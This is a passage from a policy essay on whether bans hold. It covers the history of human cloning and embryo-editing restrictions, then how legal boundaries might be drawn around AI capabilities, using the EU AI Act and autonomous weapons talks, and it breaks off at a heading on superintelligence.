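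In July 2026 the entrepreneur Bryan Johnson announced that he had cloned himself as a newborn that lived in a petri dish. *Everything We Know About Bryan Johnson’s ‘Clone’* (Prada, 2026) reports that he had most likely just banked some reprogrammed cells, which are adult cells returned to an embryo-like state by switching on a few genes. None of the three laws prohibits banking such cells, and it is hard to see why one should. But in 2009 Chinese scientists grew live mice from reprogrammed cells by putting them inside embryos that could form little except a placenta. If anyone adapted that technique to people, the result would be a clone made without nuclear transfer.

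An embryo model is a cluster of stem cells that organises itself much as an embryo does. Researchers make these models without egg or sperm, and some produce the hormone that pregnancy tests detect, according to MIT Technology Review's *The astonishing embryo models of Jacob Hanna* (2025). A model grown from one person's cells has that person's nuclear genes, so a baby that developed from it would be a clone, though nobody has shown that a model can develop that far. In 2023 a Chinese team placed monkey models in eight female monkeys. Three showed early signs of pregnancy, but no fetus formed.

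The law on these embryo models is unsettled. No American law determines when a replica embryo becomes a real one (McKay, 2026, *The Embryo Nobody Conceived, and the Law That Never Saw It Coming*). Australia's regulator treats at least one kind of model as an embryo. The next revision of France's bioethics law might change the rules there (Willows, 2026, *Embryo research and stem cells in France*).

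A ban on nuclear transfer can also forbid more than cloning. Vazquez (2026), in *Creados óvulos humanos fecundables a partir de células de la piel*, describes human eggs that scientists made from skin cells with the technique used to clone Dolly the sheep. They put a skin cell's nucleus into an emptied egg, prompted the egg to discard half the chromosomes, and added sperm. The work is preliminary, but a child born this way would have two genetic parents and so would not be a clone.

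A ban on creating a cloned person best matches what most people object to, but its scope depends on what counts as a person and as identical. A ban on placing a cloned embryo in a womb is easier to police because the procedure requires a doctor, a patient and usually a clinic.

### National laws and the American gap

Many countries passed their own laws against human cloning. France treats cloning a child as a crime against the human species, punishable by up to 30 years in prison. China relied on ministry guidelines until 2021, when it made implanting a cloned human embryo a crime with a maximum sentence of seven years.

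The United States has no general federal ban on human cloning. The House of Representatives voted in 2001 and again in 2003 to forbid both kinds of cloning, but the Senate would not agree, because many senators wanted to ban only the cloning of children. The Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical products, has claimed since 1998 that anyone trying to clone a child needs its permission, and has said it would refuse. No court has tested that claim. Congress also withholds federal money from research that creates or destroys embryos, but this rule does not apply to privately funded research.

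State laws differ widely. Michigan bans cloning both to produce children and for research. In 1997, California imposed a five-year moratorium on cloning to produce children, then made it permanent while allowing research cloning. Louisiana's ban expired in 2003. Most states have no cloning law.

### How the UN treaty failed

The same disagreement defeated the attempt at a treaty. France and Germany proposed one in 2001, and every member of the United Nations agreed that it should forbid cloning a child. Costa Rica then proposed a draft that would also ban research cloning. By autumn 2003, 45 countries supported the complete ban, including the United States, Italy and Spain, according to the United Nations' *Ad Hoc Committee on an International Convention against the Reproductive Cloning*. Fourteen countries, including Belgium, Britain, China and Japan, sponsored a rival text that let each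 government decide whether to allow research cloning.

Neither draft came to a vote. On 6 November 2003 Iran, on behalf of the Islamic countries, proposed postponing the debate for two years, and the motion passed by 80 votes to 79, with 15 abstentions. The General Assembly shortened the delay to one year, but the two camps were no closer in 2004 and settled for a declaration.

The UN declaration asked governments to ban all forms of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity" or put human life at risk, according to the United Nations' *Legal Committee Recommends UN Declaration on Human Cloning to General Assembly* (2005). A government that sees nothing undignified in research cloning can read this as permission. The General Assembly adopted the declaration on 8 March 2005 by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. Britain voted against it because the text did not explicitly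 allow research cloning, and said its own research would continue as before, according to PET's *UN adopts non binding human cloning ban*. China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore also voted no, so apart from the United States, most of the countries with strong cloning research rejected the declaration even though it had no legal force.

Supporters of the complete ban opposed the narrower treaty, arguing that once laboratories kept cloned embryos, somebody could secretly implant one in a woman, and no decent government would force her to end the pregnancy. The argument is reasonable, but no pregnancy is known to have resulted from the cloned human embryos that laboratories have made for stem cells since at least 2013. Few laboratories do this work, so the risk has not been tested much.

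The negotiations also suggest that governments were not very worried that a cloned child would be born soon. Both camps could have agreed at any time to a treaty banning reproductive cloning, but each preferred to hold out for its position on research.

### What the monkeys showed

Macaques are the best available guide to the danger because they are the closest relatives of humans cloned by nuclear transfer. Scientific American reported that before 2018, no monkey pregnancy produced with the Dolly method had lasted beyond 80 days. Then a team at the Institute of Neuroscience in Shanghai treated the embryos with substances that help reset the body cell's nucleus to an embryonic state.

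| Experiment | Embryos transferred | Surrogates | Live births | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-tailed macaques, cells from a fetus (2018) | 79 | 21 | 2 | Both survived |
| Long-tailed macaques, cells from adults (2018) | 181 | 42 | 2 | Both died within hours |
| Long-tailed macaques, cells from a gene-edited young adult (2019) | 325 | 65 | 5 | Five clones with the edited gene |
| Rhesus macaques, standard method (2024) | 484 | 96 | 1 | Died within a day |
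| Rhesus macaques, replaced placenta (2024) | 11 | 7 | 1 | Healthy after more than two years |

The 2018 figures come from Live Science's *Monkeys Have Been Cloned, Paving the Way for Human Cloning* and from GeekWire, which gave the total of 260 embryos. *Cloning of a gene-edited macaque monkey by somatic cell nuclear transfer* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2019) reported the next five births, and *Reprogramming mechanism dissection and trophoblast replacement application* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reported the rhesus results. Altogether, the experiments used 231 surrogates to produce eight monkeys that lived beyond their first day, or about 29 for each monkey.

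Many of the failures came after a pregnancy had begun. In 2018, 22 surrogates became pregnant with clones of adult monkeys, and none had an infant that lived. Liao and colleagues traced part of the problem to chemical tags on the DNA that control which genes are active. An embryo normally uses only the mother's or only the father's copy of certain genes. In the clones, some of these genes had lost the tags that silence one copy. The placentas were more than one and a half times as thick as normal, and some contained heavy calcium deposits.

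To solve this, the team gave the clone a better placenta. They removed the inner cells of an ordinary fertilised embryo and replaced them with those of a cloned embryo. Two of the seven surrogates became pregnant. One lost twins on day 106, and the other gave birth to the healthy male.

One birth from 11 embryos looks much better than one from 484, but the difference could easily be luck. The 11 were also the best survivors of 113 cloned embryos, so the success rate from the beginning was 0.9%. In people, the method would also mean taking apart a fertilised embryo for every clone, which would add to the objections.

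Success rates in women might be higher, since fertility clinics have decades of experience with human embryos. Nobody can find out without putting women through pregnancies that will probably fail.

### People who said they had done it

In December 2002 Clonaid, a company linked to the Raëlian religious movement, announced the birth of a cloned girl called Eve. A DNA test could have shown within days whether she was a clone, but the company never allowed one. The Italian fertility doctor Severino Antinori also claimed to have cloned babies, but produced no evidence.

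Panos Zavos, a fertility specialist working in the United States, made a more modest claim. In 2009 he said he had placed 11 cloned embryos in four women and that none had become pregnant. At the success rate of the 2019 monkey experiment, 11 embryos would have had about a one in six chance of producing a birth, so his report of failure is believable. In *The Father of Human Cloning Speaks Out*, Vaughn (2026) published a 2020 conversation with him and remarked that the public had hardly discussed human cloning for about sixteen years.

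If Zavos told the truth, neither law nor disgust deterred everyone, and at least four women were willing to try.

### Separating the causes

Four things could have prevented a cloned child: legal penalties, revulsion, the danger to mother and child, and better ways to get what cloning offers. They usually occur together. Jose Cibelli, one of the first scientists to try to clone human embryos, mentioned illegality, safety and the "yuck factor" in a single interview quoted in Tangermann's *A Startup Has Been Quietly Pitching Cloned Human Bodies*. Cases where at least one of the four is missing are more informative.

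Research cloning is the clearest case. It endangers no child, and Britain has allowed it under licence throughout. But it needs many eggs. When scientists in Oregon first obtained stem cells from cloned monkey embryos in 2007, they used 152 eggs for each line of cells, according to Scientific American. The South Korean scientist Hwang Woo-suk had used more than 2,000 human eggs without obtaining a single line, and faked his results. In the same month as the Oregon paper, Japanese and American teams reported making human stem cells without eggs, by reprogramming skin cells. Ian Wilmut, who led the work on Dolly and held a British licence to clone human embryos, announced that he would switch to the new method, and most of the field did the same. Neither the law nor public opinion had changed that month, so the new method is almost certainly why researchers moved away from cloning.

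Substitutes explain less about why people haven't cloned children. Most infertile couples can use ordinary fertility treatment or donated sperm or eggs, and few would choose a child who is one partner's genetic twin. But some people want a copy of a particular individual. Pet owners pay companies about $50,000 for a clone, according to IFLScience's *So You've Decided To Clone Your Pet For $50,000* (2026), though they could get another dog for much less. Grieving parents might pay far more to clone a child. Pet cloning also involves failed pregnancies, but they happen to animals, and customers evidently accept them.

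Legal penalties alone are a weak explanation. Most American states have no ban, and no clinic in those states has produced a clone, although the federal agency's threat may have discouraged some. Doctors also cross borders when a technique works. In 2016 a New York doctor, John Zhang, announced the birth of a boy conceived by moving the nucleus of his mother's egg into a donor's egg, to avoid an inherited disease. American rules blocked the procedure, so Zhang transferred the embryo in Mexico.

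Human cloning disgusts many people, and polls consistently find that large majorities of Americans consider it wrong. But many people also found test-tube babies repellent before Louise Brown was born in 1978. A few weeks after her birth, a Gallup poll found 60% of Americans in favour of the procedure. She was healthy, and the same doctors could promise other couples a fair chance of a healthy child, which a cloner could not.

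The danger therefore best explains why there are no cloned children. Hi-News.ru's *Почему ученые до сих пор не клонировали человека* (2026) takes a similar view, ranking the danger and the lack of any need for clones above ethics and government bans. That ranking seems right for the years since Dolly, but it treats the danger as fixed. Scientists improved animal cloning by practising on hundreds of surrogates. Law and disgust have prevented anyone from practising on women at that scale, and have kept nearly everyone with the necessary skill from trying. The bans may therefore look unnecessary now only because they helped keep human cloning dangerous, and nobody knows how much safer it would be today without them.

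A stronger test of the bans may come from people who want organs rather than children. In March 2026 MIT Technology Review reported that John Schloendorn, founder of the American company R3 Bio, had pitched "brainless clones" as a source of spare organs or even whole replacement bodies. The company denies that it intends to create human clones and says it is raising money for monkey organs grown without a brain. Cloning has no good substitute for this purpose, because reprogrammed cells cannot yet supply a whole kidney or liver. The European protocol might not cover a brainless clone. A government could decide that it was not a human being, and if its makers had disabled the genes for a brain, they could argue that it no longer shared anyone's full set of genes. A law against placing a cloned embryo in a womb would apply more clearly, at least until artificial wombs are available.

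## Edited human embryos: whether scientists can hold a line without a treaty

Nobody has confirmed the birth of a cloned child, but three children have been born from embryos that the scientist He Jiankui edited in China. He did this within three years of a summit where leading geneticists had called it irresponsible. No worldwide treaty covered embryo editing, and scientists were relying largely on their own restraint, which had worked for a short time in the 1970s.

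### What makes an embryo different from a patient

Most gene editing uses CRISPR, a molecular tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place. Scientists then try to steer how the cell repairs the cut so that the gene changes. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) lists what can go wrong: the tool can cut in the wrong place, the repair can delete DNA, or the cell can lose a whole chromosome. A newer method, base editing, avoids some of this damage by changing single letters of DNA without cutting through both strands.

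Doctors already edit patients' body cells, and American regulators approved a CRISPR treatment for sickle cell disease in 2023. If such a treatment goes wrong, the harm almost certainly ends with the patient. An edit to a one-cell embryo can reach every cell of the future child, including the eggs or sperm, so the child's descendants may inherit any mistake. They may also inherit the benefit, whereas patients with edited body cells can still pass on the original disease, as KSL's *Gene-edited babies are now closer to becoming a reality* points out.

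Edited embryos are also hard to check. CRISPR often changes some of an embryo's cells and not others, a result called mosaicism. A clinic can safely remove only a few cells for testing, and these may look correct when others are not.

Few couples need embryo editing to avoid passing on a disease. Most can have several embryos tested and choose a healthy one, unless every embryo would inherit the condition. Undark cites an estimate of fewer than a dozen such births a year in the United States for 19 single-gene disorders. Up to 200 couples in India may be certain to pass on the blood disorder beta thalassaemia, and thousands in sub-Saharan Africa may be certain to pass on sickle cell disease. At a 2025 meeting in Berkeley, the biologist and company founder Max Berry concluded from the small numbers that heritable editing "is Only for Enhancement", such as making children taller or cleverer.

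### The pause of 1974

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus could cause tumours in rodents, and colleagues worried about what would happen if the bacteria escaped.

In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone experiments that would give bacteria new toxins, new resistance to antibiotics, or DNA from animal viruses. Nobody is known to have broken the pause. The following February about 140 scientists met at Asilomar, in California, and replaced the pause with graded precautions. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. A few experiments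 stayed off limits. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned the scheme into rules for the researchers it funded. It began relaxing them within a few years because no harm had appeared.

The pause lasted only about seven months, and the scientists who followed it wanted to get back to work. They could also answer the main question themselves, which was how to keep bacteria inside a laboratory. The organisers deliberately left ethics and biological weapons off the agenda. Compliance weakened once money was at stake. In 1977 a San Francisco team racing to clone the insulin gene used a piece of carrier DNA before the NIH had certified it. The team later said they had destroyed the results.

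Asilomar is therefore a good precedent for a short halt while experts work out safety rules, but a weaker one for embryo editing, where people also disagree about whether anyone should do it even if it is safe.

### Which rules bind whom

Berg and David Baltimore, another Asilomar organiser, were among the scientists who met in Napa, California, in January 2015 to discuss CRISPR. They urged colleagues not to start pregnancies with edited embryos. That April a Chinese team published the first edits to human embryos, which could not have developed into children. The organisers of the December summit then said that any clinical use would need evidence of safety and broad agreement in society.

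| Layer | What it restricts | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Summit statements of 2015, 2018 and 2023 | Pregnancies with edited embryos, until conditions are met | Nobody, legally |
| Oviedo Convention, a European treaty of 1997 | Any intervention meant to change the DNA of descendants | About 30 countries, but not Britain or Germany |
| US budget rider, since 2015 | Official review of trials with edited embryos | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), one year at a time |
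| National laws | Usually, placing an edited embryo in a womb | Everyone in the country |
| Funders | Grants for the work. The NIH pays for no editing of human embryos | Scientists who want the money |
| Journals | Publication of unethical experiments | Scientists who want to publish |

The Oviedo Convention is binding, but each member has to punish offenders through its own courts. Britain and Germany have their own bans. In a 2020 survey, the bioethicist Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that 75 of the 96 countries with a relevant policy prohibited heritable editing, five of them with possible exceptions. None of the 96 explicitly allowed it.

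The American rider bars the FDA from spending money on any application that involves an edited embryo. Anyone who wants to test a new treatment on people must apply to the agency first. Because the FDA has to treat an application involving an edited embryo as if it never arrived, the trial can't legally start. A House subcommittee dropped the rider in 2019, but the full committee restored it within weeks. Ben Hurlbut, who studies science and society at Arizona State University, told Undark that the rider has "held a line" while people discuss whether the halt should be permanent.

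The rider does not restrict laboratory work. In KTVU's *Bay Area scientist launches new company with sights on gene-edited babies*, the Stanford law professor Hank Greely explained that no federal statute makes it illegal to edit a human embryo and that most states allow it. He said the FDA has authority only when somebody puts the embryo into a person.

### How He Jiankui broke the ban

In 2017 He Jiankui, a biophysicist at a university in Shenzhen, began recruiting couples in which the man had HIV and the woman did not. He planned to disable CCR5 in their embryos, the gene for a protein that most strains of HIV use to enter cells. The couples did not need this to have healthy children, because clinics could already separate sperm from the virus.

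Twin girls were born in October 2018. According to He Jiankui's own data, the editing had changed both copies of the CCR5 gene in one twin but only one copy in the other, who would have partial protection from HIV at best. None of the changes matched the natural mutation that makes some people resistant to the virus. The parents knew about the unedited copy before the embryo transfer and chose to go ahead.

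Other scientists knew about He Jiankui's project before it became public. Michael Deem, his former doctoral supervisor at Rice University in Texas, worked on it. The Nobel laureate Craig Mello learned of the pregnancy by email in April 2018 and objected in his reply, but remained an adviser to one of He Jiankui's companies. Several scientists in California had heard about the plan, and some tried to talk He Jiankui out of it. None of these scientists is known to have alerted a regulator.

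The secret came out because He Jiankui wanted the work to be famous. He had hired a publicist, given the Associated Press early access and entered the trial in a public Chinese register. A reporter for *MIT Technology Review* found the entry and published the story on 25 November, two days before the second international summit opened in Hong Kong. Baltimore, who chaired the summit, called the affair "a failure of self-regulation by the scientific community".

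Chinese health ministry guidelines had forbidden pregnancies with gene-edited embryos since 2003 but set no clear penalty, so prosecutors charged He Jiankui with practising medicine illegally. In December 2019 a court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan, about $430,000. Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology's future uses* notes that the court also revealed the birth of a third edited baby. Two collaborators received lighter sentences, and all three had forged ethics documents, according to Viterbi Conversations in Ethics' *Build-A-Baby*.

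In 2021 China made it a crime to implant an edited embryo, with a maximum sentence of seven years, the same as for implanting a cloned one. In a talk summarised in Foong's *The Likely Future of Heritable Human Genome Editing* (2025), Greely said that He Jiankui was free and still doing gene-editing research, without support from the Chinese government.

Denis Rebrikov, a molecular biologist in Moscow, acted more openly. In 2019 he announced that he wanted to implant edited embryos, first to prevent HIV infection and later to prevent inherited deafness, and said he would seek official permission. Russia's health ministry called clinical use premature, and no pregnancy is known to have followed. His group had already edited human embryos in the laboratory, so the case is fairly good evidence that the restrictions can stop someone who wants to go further but is willing to ask first.

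### The argument over a moratorium

In March 2019, scientists and ethicists in seven countries called for a five-year moratorium, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *Call for moratorium on heritable gene editing* (2019). They included Berg and two CRISPR pioneers, Emmanuelle Charpentier and Feng Zhang. Francis Collins, then director of the NIH, strongly backed the proposal, according to BioEdge's *Scientists split over value of moratorium on editing the human germline*.

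Supporters of a five-year moratorium thought the earlier statements had left too much room for interpretation. A 2017 report from the American science academies had said that trials might be acceptable for serious diseases under strict conditions, and He Jiankui cited it in his defence. An unconditional moratorium would be much harder to interpret as permitting a pregnancy. The proposal also asked each government to make its own public commitment, so the decision would no longer rest with scientists alone.

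Baltimore, Berg's old ally from Asilomar, disagreed. He thought the word "moratorium" implied rules too rigid for a fast-changing science. Jennifer Doudna, another CRISPR pioneer, preferred strict international standards because she feared a moratorium would have no clear end and offer no path to responsible use. Other critics said someone who had ignored the existing guidelines would ignore a moratorium too.

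The last objection is right about He Jiankui, but not about everyone whose help he needed. He reportedly kept some of the medical staff in the dark and had other men take blood tests in place of his volunteers, to get round a ban on fertility treatment for people with HIV. Those deceptions suggest that the hospital would have refused to take part if it had known what he was doing. A clear worldwide rule, with somewhere to report a breach, might also have given Mello and the Californians a reason to do more than complain in private.

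Doudna's worry about the end date applies less to this proposal, which had a fixed term and set out how a country could proceed afterwards. Both camps agreed on the main point, that nobody should start a pregnancy with an edited embryo yet. Governments never jointly committed to the moratorium. An international commission in 2020 described the narrow cases in which a first use might be acceptable, and the 2023 summit in London repeated that nobody had shown the technique to be safe.

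### Britain's exception for mitochondria

Britain has allowed one kind of heritable change since 2015 and still bans the rest. Mitochondria have 37 genes of their own, which a child gets from its mother, and faults in these genes can cause fatal diseases. British doctors fertilise the mother's egg and a donor's egg, then replace the nuclear DNA in the donor's egg with the parents' nuclear DNA. The child gets healthy mitochondria from the donor, and a daughter will pass them on to her own children.

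British law bars clinics from implanting embryos with altered DNA. In 2008 Parliament gave ministers the power to propose an exception for serious mitochondrial disease, and in February 2015 the House of Commons approved one by 382 votes to 128. A clinic needs a licence for the procedure, and the fertility regulator must also approve each patient. The exception does not cover changes to nuclear DNA.

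The only licensed clinic, in Newcastle, reported in July 2025 that eight babies had been born to seven of the 22 women it had treated. All were developing normally, although some had a small proportion of their mother's faulty mitochondria. Ten years after opponents warned that the exception would lead to designer babies, Britain had not extended it to edited nuclear DNA.

The boundary probably held because an embryologist can tell whether a procedure replaces mitochondria or rewrites a gene in the nucleus. An exception for editing nuclear genes to prevent "serious disease" would be harder to contain, because the same tool could change a gene for height, and people disagree about what counts as serious. Britain also had a regulator that had been licensing and inspecting fertility clinics since 1991. The United States has nothing similar, and its rider blocks mitochondrial replacement as well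 as the editing of nuclear genes. That is why the New York doctor John Zhang had gone to Mexico.

### New companies and new laws

For several years after the scandal, hardly anyone proposed to sell embryo editing. In 2025 at least three American companies appeared with that ambition.

| Company | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Bootstrap Bio, California | Says it stopped work in late 2025 |
| Manhattan Genomics, New York | Closed by March 2026 after a dispute between its founders |
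| Preventive, San Francisco | Researching safety, with $30 million from investors |
| Origin Genomics, New York | Founded in March 2026 by Cathy Tie, who had co-founded Manhattan Genomics |

*Wired* reported that Bootstrap Bio and Manhattan Genomics had failed over money and internal conflict, so their closure is little evidence of the ban's effect. Fortune (2025) reports that Preventive's backers include Brian Armstrong, the head of the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, and Oliver Mulherin, the husband of OpenAI's Sam Altman. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Preventive was considering work in countries where embryo editing is legal, possibly the United Arab Emirates. Preventive replied that it was doing only preclinical research, according to NewsNation's *Genetically engineered babies*. Stein's *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Origin Genomics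 was testing its methods on cells in New York and hoped to show that the benefits outweigh the risks.

Three professional bodies responded to the commercial interest in May 2025 by calling for a ten-year worldwide moratorium. Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025) describes them as representing scientists, companies and patients in gene and cell therapy. ISCT (2025), one of the three, argued that evidence on safety was lacking, that progress in other treatments left few uses for embryo editing, and that there was no ethical agreement. According to BioNews' *International call for moratorium on genome editing of the human germline*, the call has no legal force but is meant to guide national parliaments. The three bodies also have a commercial reason to want a halt, though this doesn't make their safety argument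 wrong. Their members develop treatments for people already born, and a scandal over edited babies could damage the whole field. Smith and Hunt's *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* repeated the case for a halt in August 2026.

By then laboratory research had moved closer to what the companies wanted. In June 2026 Dieter Egli's team at Columbia University reported using base editing on one-cell human embryos. According to Scientific American, the embryos had few unwanted changes, but most were still mosaics. They survived only when the team delivered the editor as a protein, and stopped developing when it used RNA. Egli called clinical use premature. Later that month Newcastle University's *First use of precision editing reveals role of master gene* (2026) announced a separate study that used base editing to learn what one gene does in early embryos.

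Neither project broke a rule about pregnancies. But Alexis Komor, a gene-editing researcher in San Diego, told Scientific American that a "gentleman's agreement" had limited such work in American universities, and that the Columbia team may have broken it. Congress withholds federal money from such work, but foreign institutes, a foundation and a genetic testing company paid for the team's research. Egli rejected Komor's view that the work opens the way to enhancement, saying that the toxicity his team found could not be justified without a medical need.

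National law has moved in the opposite direction. Japan considered legislating in 2019 but held off because nobody there was using the technique on patients, according to Adnkronos' *Japan Eyes Ban on Gene-Edited Babies* (2025). On 17 July 2026 its parliament banned implanting edited embryos in people or animals, punishable by up to ten years in prison, a fine of ten million yen, or both, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Enacts Bill to Regulate Gene-Edited "Designer Babies"*. The law also covers embryos made from eggs or sperm grown from stem cells. Basic research remains legal, but scientists must send the government a plan and wait 60 days before starting, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan enacts bill to regulate gene-edited 'designer babies'* (2026). An expert panel had concluded that guidelines needed legal backing to be effective, according to Science Japan.

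### Whether the line held, and what happens as editing gets cheaper

The ban on starting pregnancies with edited embryos has mostly held. In eleven years one scientist is known to have broken it, and he went to prison. There is better evidence than with cloning that people are tempted, since Rebrikov asked to go ahead and investors have put tens of millions of dollars into the idea. Still, as with cloning, the danger to the child explains much of the restraint. Preventive and Origin Genomics both say they are still studying safety, and they might be doing so even if no law prevented them from going ahead.

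Self-restraint by scientists has worked less well than the laws. It failed to stop He Jiankui, and colleagues who knew about his plan kept quiet. It also seems to be weakening in the laboratory. A science reporter wrote in 2026, in an article collected by the Center for Genetics and Society, that some researchers secretly favour a more relaxed approach but are mostly too timid to say so, mindful of what happened to He Jiankui. If fear is keeping them silent, opinion could change quickly once a few respected scientists speak up.

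Cost will matter too. Lucas Harrington, who later co-founded Preventive, estimated in 2024 that editing an embryo could cost as little as a few thousand dollars, whereas gene therapies for patients often cost millions. The bottleneck explanation gives little reason to expect the line to hold here, because fertility clinics around the world already inject sperm into eggs, and adding an editing tool takes similar skill. Patents are one point of control. The Broad Institute in Massachusetts, which licenses base editing and a related method, told Undark that its written licences prohibit heritable use. But a clinic could ignore the patents in a country where they don't apply.

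A private company also has less to lose than a university scientist. It doesn't need public grants or a journal's approval, but it does need investors, doctors and customers, some of whom care about their reputations. Berry told the Berkeley meeting that, with enough money, a team could probably implant edited embryos abroad within 12 to 24 months. The three professional bodies estimate that understanding the risks would take much more than a decade of research. If both are roughly right, a company could offer the procedure for years before anyone knows whether it is safe.

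The American rider might not last that long, since it lapses unless Congress renews it every year. Manhattan Genomics had said it wanted the rider revised. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Serial Entrepreneur and "Frankenstein's" Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup* reports that Tie has also pointed to state "Right to Try" laws, which let some patients use unapproved treatments, as a way around the federal rules. Nobody has tested that idea in court. *Rochester bioethicist urges rules before heritable gene editing advances* (2026) reports that Lainie Friedman Ross and Emily Packard Dawson want enforceable international rules before clinical use begins.

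Even a treaty would be hard to enforce against a clinic that kept quiet. An edited child looks like any other, and proving an edit would usually mean comparing the child's DNA with the parents'. He Jiankui was easy to catch because he wanted recognition. A company selling the service would be easier to detect than a doctor with a few rich clients, because it would have to advertise.

The birth of a healthy edited child could weaken the ban more than a failed attempt would. Krishanu Saha, a biomedical engineer in Wisconsin, told Scientific American that some people already take the Chinese twins as a sign that embryo editing is safe, because nobody has reported any problems. Two children can't show that, especially when some harms might appear only in adulthood or in the twins' own children. But healthy babies helped make test-tube fertilisation acceptable, and parents who want an edited child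 may not wait for thirty years of follow-up.

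## Where a line could be drawn around an AI capability

Few boundaries in AI are as clear as Britain's line between replacing mitochondria and editing genes. A trained model is a file of numbers, and people can use the same file to write a shop's billing software or to help design a more powerful model.

Earlier bans drew their boundaries in five ways, and each tends to fail differently:

- **By purpose.** The Biological Weapons Convention forbids germs held for anything but peaceful purposes. This wording covers new inventions automatically, but nobody can see a purpose, so a violator needs only a believable excuse.
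- **By designed effect.** The laser protocol covers weapons designed to blind. A maker can claim to have designed the weapon for something else, and a tool with an innocent design can do the same harm.
- **By method.** Some cloning laws forbid nuclear transfer. A method is easier to check, but people may find another route to the same result.
- **By a number.** The 1868 ban on explosive bullets applied below 400 grams. Anyone can check a number, but it only stands in for the danger, and technology can change around it, as it did around the export limits on drones.
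- **By licence.** The shogunate let gunsmiths fill only the orders it approved. A licence amounts to a ban only while the authority refuses nearly everyone, and the shogun stopped refusing once he needed guns.

All five kinds appear in four recent texts on AI: the European Union's AI Act of 2024, draft UN language on autonomous weapons, a bill introduced in the US Congress in September 2026, and a draft treaty against superintelligence.

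| Boundary | AI rule or proposal | What an inspector would have to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | EU AI Act: no inferring workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons | Why the employer uses the software |
| Designed effect | US bill: no system that outperforms people at most mental tasks | What the system can do |
| Method | UN draft: limits on weapons that choose and attack targets without human intervention | How the weapon picks a target |
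| Number | Draft treaty: no training run above 10^24 operations | How many calculations the developer used |
| Licence | US bill: after a pause, only chartered companies may build advanced AI | Whether the company has a charter and obeys it |

The American bill doesn't fit its row exactly. Unlike the maker of a laser, who decides what the laser will do, the developer of a general AI model often finds out what the model can do by testing it after it is built. A ban on systems "designed" to be superintelligent would be easy to avoid, so the bill refers to what a system can do.

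### The EU's forbidden uses

Article 5 of the AI Act has forbidden eight practices since 2 February 2025.

| Forbidden practice | Main limit or exception |
|---|---|
| Manipulating people with hidden or deceptive techniques | Applies only if significant harm results or is reasonably likely |
| Exploiting people's age, disability or poverty | Same harm test |
| Scoring people on their behaviour or character | Applies only if they then suffer unrelated or disproportionate treatment |
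| Predicting that a person will commit a crime | Applies only to predictions based solely on profiling or personality |
| Building facial recognition databases by untargeted scraping of images | Targeted collection is outside the ban |
| Inferring emotions at work or in education | Medical and safety uses |
| Using biometric data to infer a person's race, politics, religion or sexuality | Labelling or filtering lawfully acquired data |
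| Identifying people live in public places for the police | Searches for certain victims, imminent threats to life, and suspects in listed serious crimes |

Most of these bans depend on purpose or setting, and none forbids a capability outright. In an example from the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025, a call centre may not use software to track its employees' emotions, but Article 5 does not stop it from using similar software on its customers. An inspector who examined only the program could not tell whether the call centre was breaking the law.

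Unlike the laser protocol, the rule on manipulation doesn't depend on intent alone. It covers techniques with "the objective, or the effect" of distorting someone's behaviour, so a company can't escape it by saying it meant no harm. But an investigator still has to link the technique to a significant harm, which may be difficult when millions of people saw slightly different messages.

The last ban in the table is partly a licence, because police can use live identification if a judge or an independent authority approves each use beforehand. In an emergency, they can start first and apply within 24 hours. The country must also have passed a law allowing such searches. None of the Act applies to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it does not cover the uses that rival governments worry about most.

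A company that breaks Article 5 faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. National authorities enforce the bans and could impose fines from August 2025, but many governments missed that month's deadline for naming an authority. No fines became public in the first year of the bans, which could mean that companies complied or that nobody was checking.

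In 2026 European lawmakers extended the list to AI systems that make sexualised images of real people without their consent. Users of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, had produced large numbers of these images in January. The European Parliament and the member governments each backed the ban in March, and their negotiators agreed on a joint text in May. Parliament's version exempted systems with effective safeguards against making the images. Without that exemption, the ban could have covered almost any image generator, since most can produce a nude figure and a recognisable face.

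### Weapons that choose their own targets

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the 1980 convention that produced the laser protocol. They still disagree about what an autonomous weapon is.

The United States defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The draft text in the UN talks uses a similar description. Both draw the line by how the target is chosen, because a missile does the same damage whether a person or a program picks the target.

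A definition this wide includes weapons that navies have used for decades. The Phalanx gun, which American warships have carried since 1980, can detect and shoot down an incoming missile by itself, because a sailor would react too slowly. Few governments want to ban it. In 2018 China proposed a much narrower definition. It covered a weapon only if it was lethal, operated without human intervention from start to finish, could not be stopped once started, killed indiscriminately and taught itself new behaviour. Hardly any general would want a weapon that nobody could switch off, so a ban based on this definition would require armies to give up almost nothing.

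Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross has proposed a partial ban on autonomous weapons. It would prohibit those whose effects a user can't sufficiently predict and those that target people, and restrict the rest by target, place and duration. The Phalanx gun would remain legal for defending ships against missiles.

The line between autonomous and human-controlled weapons may fall within a single attack. Suppose a drone operator picks out a lorry on a screen, and software then steers the drone for the last 500 metres because the enemy is jamming the radio link. A person chose the target, so most definitions would not count the drone as autonomous. If the software can also switch to a second lorry when the first drives into a tunnel, the same drone probably does count. A software update could add that feature without changing anything an inspector could see from outside.

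The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked governments to conclude a treaty by 2026. In late 2025 more than 150 countries voted for a General Assembly resolution on the subject, while the United States and Russia voted against it. The Geneva talks, which work by consensus, had until the convention's review conference in November 2026 to settle the elements of a possible agreement. In late 2026 there was still no treaty.

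### Defining superintelligence

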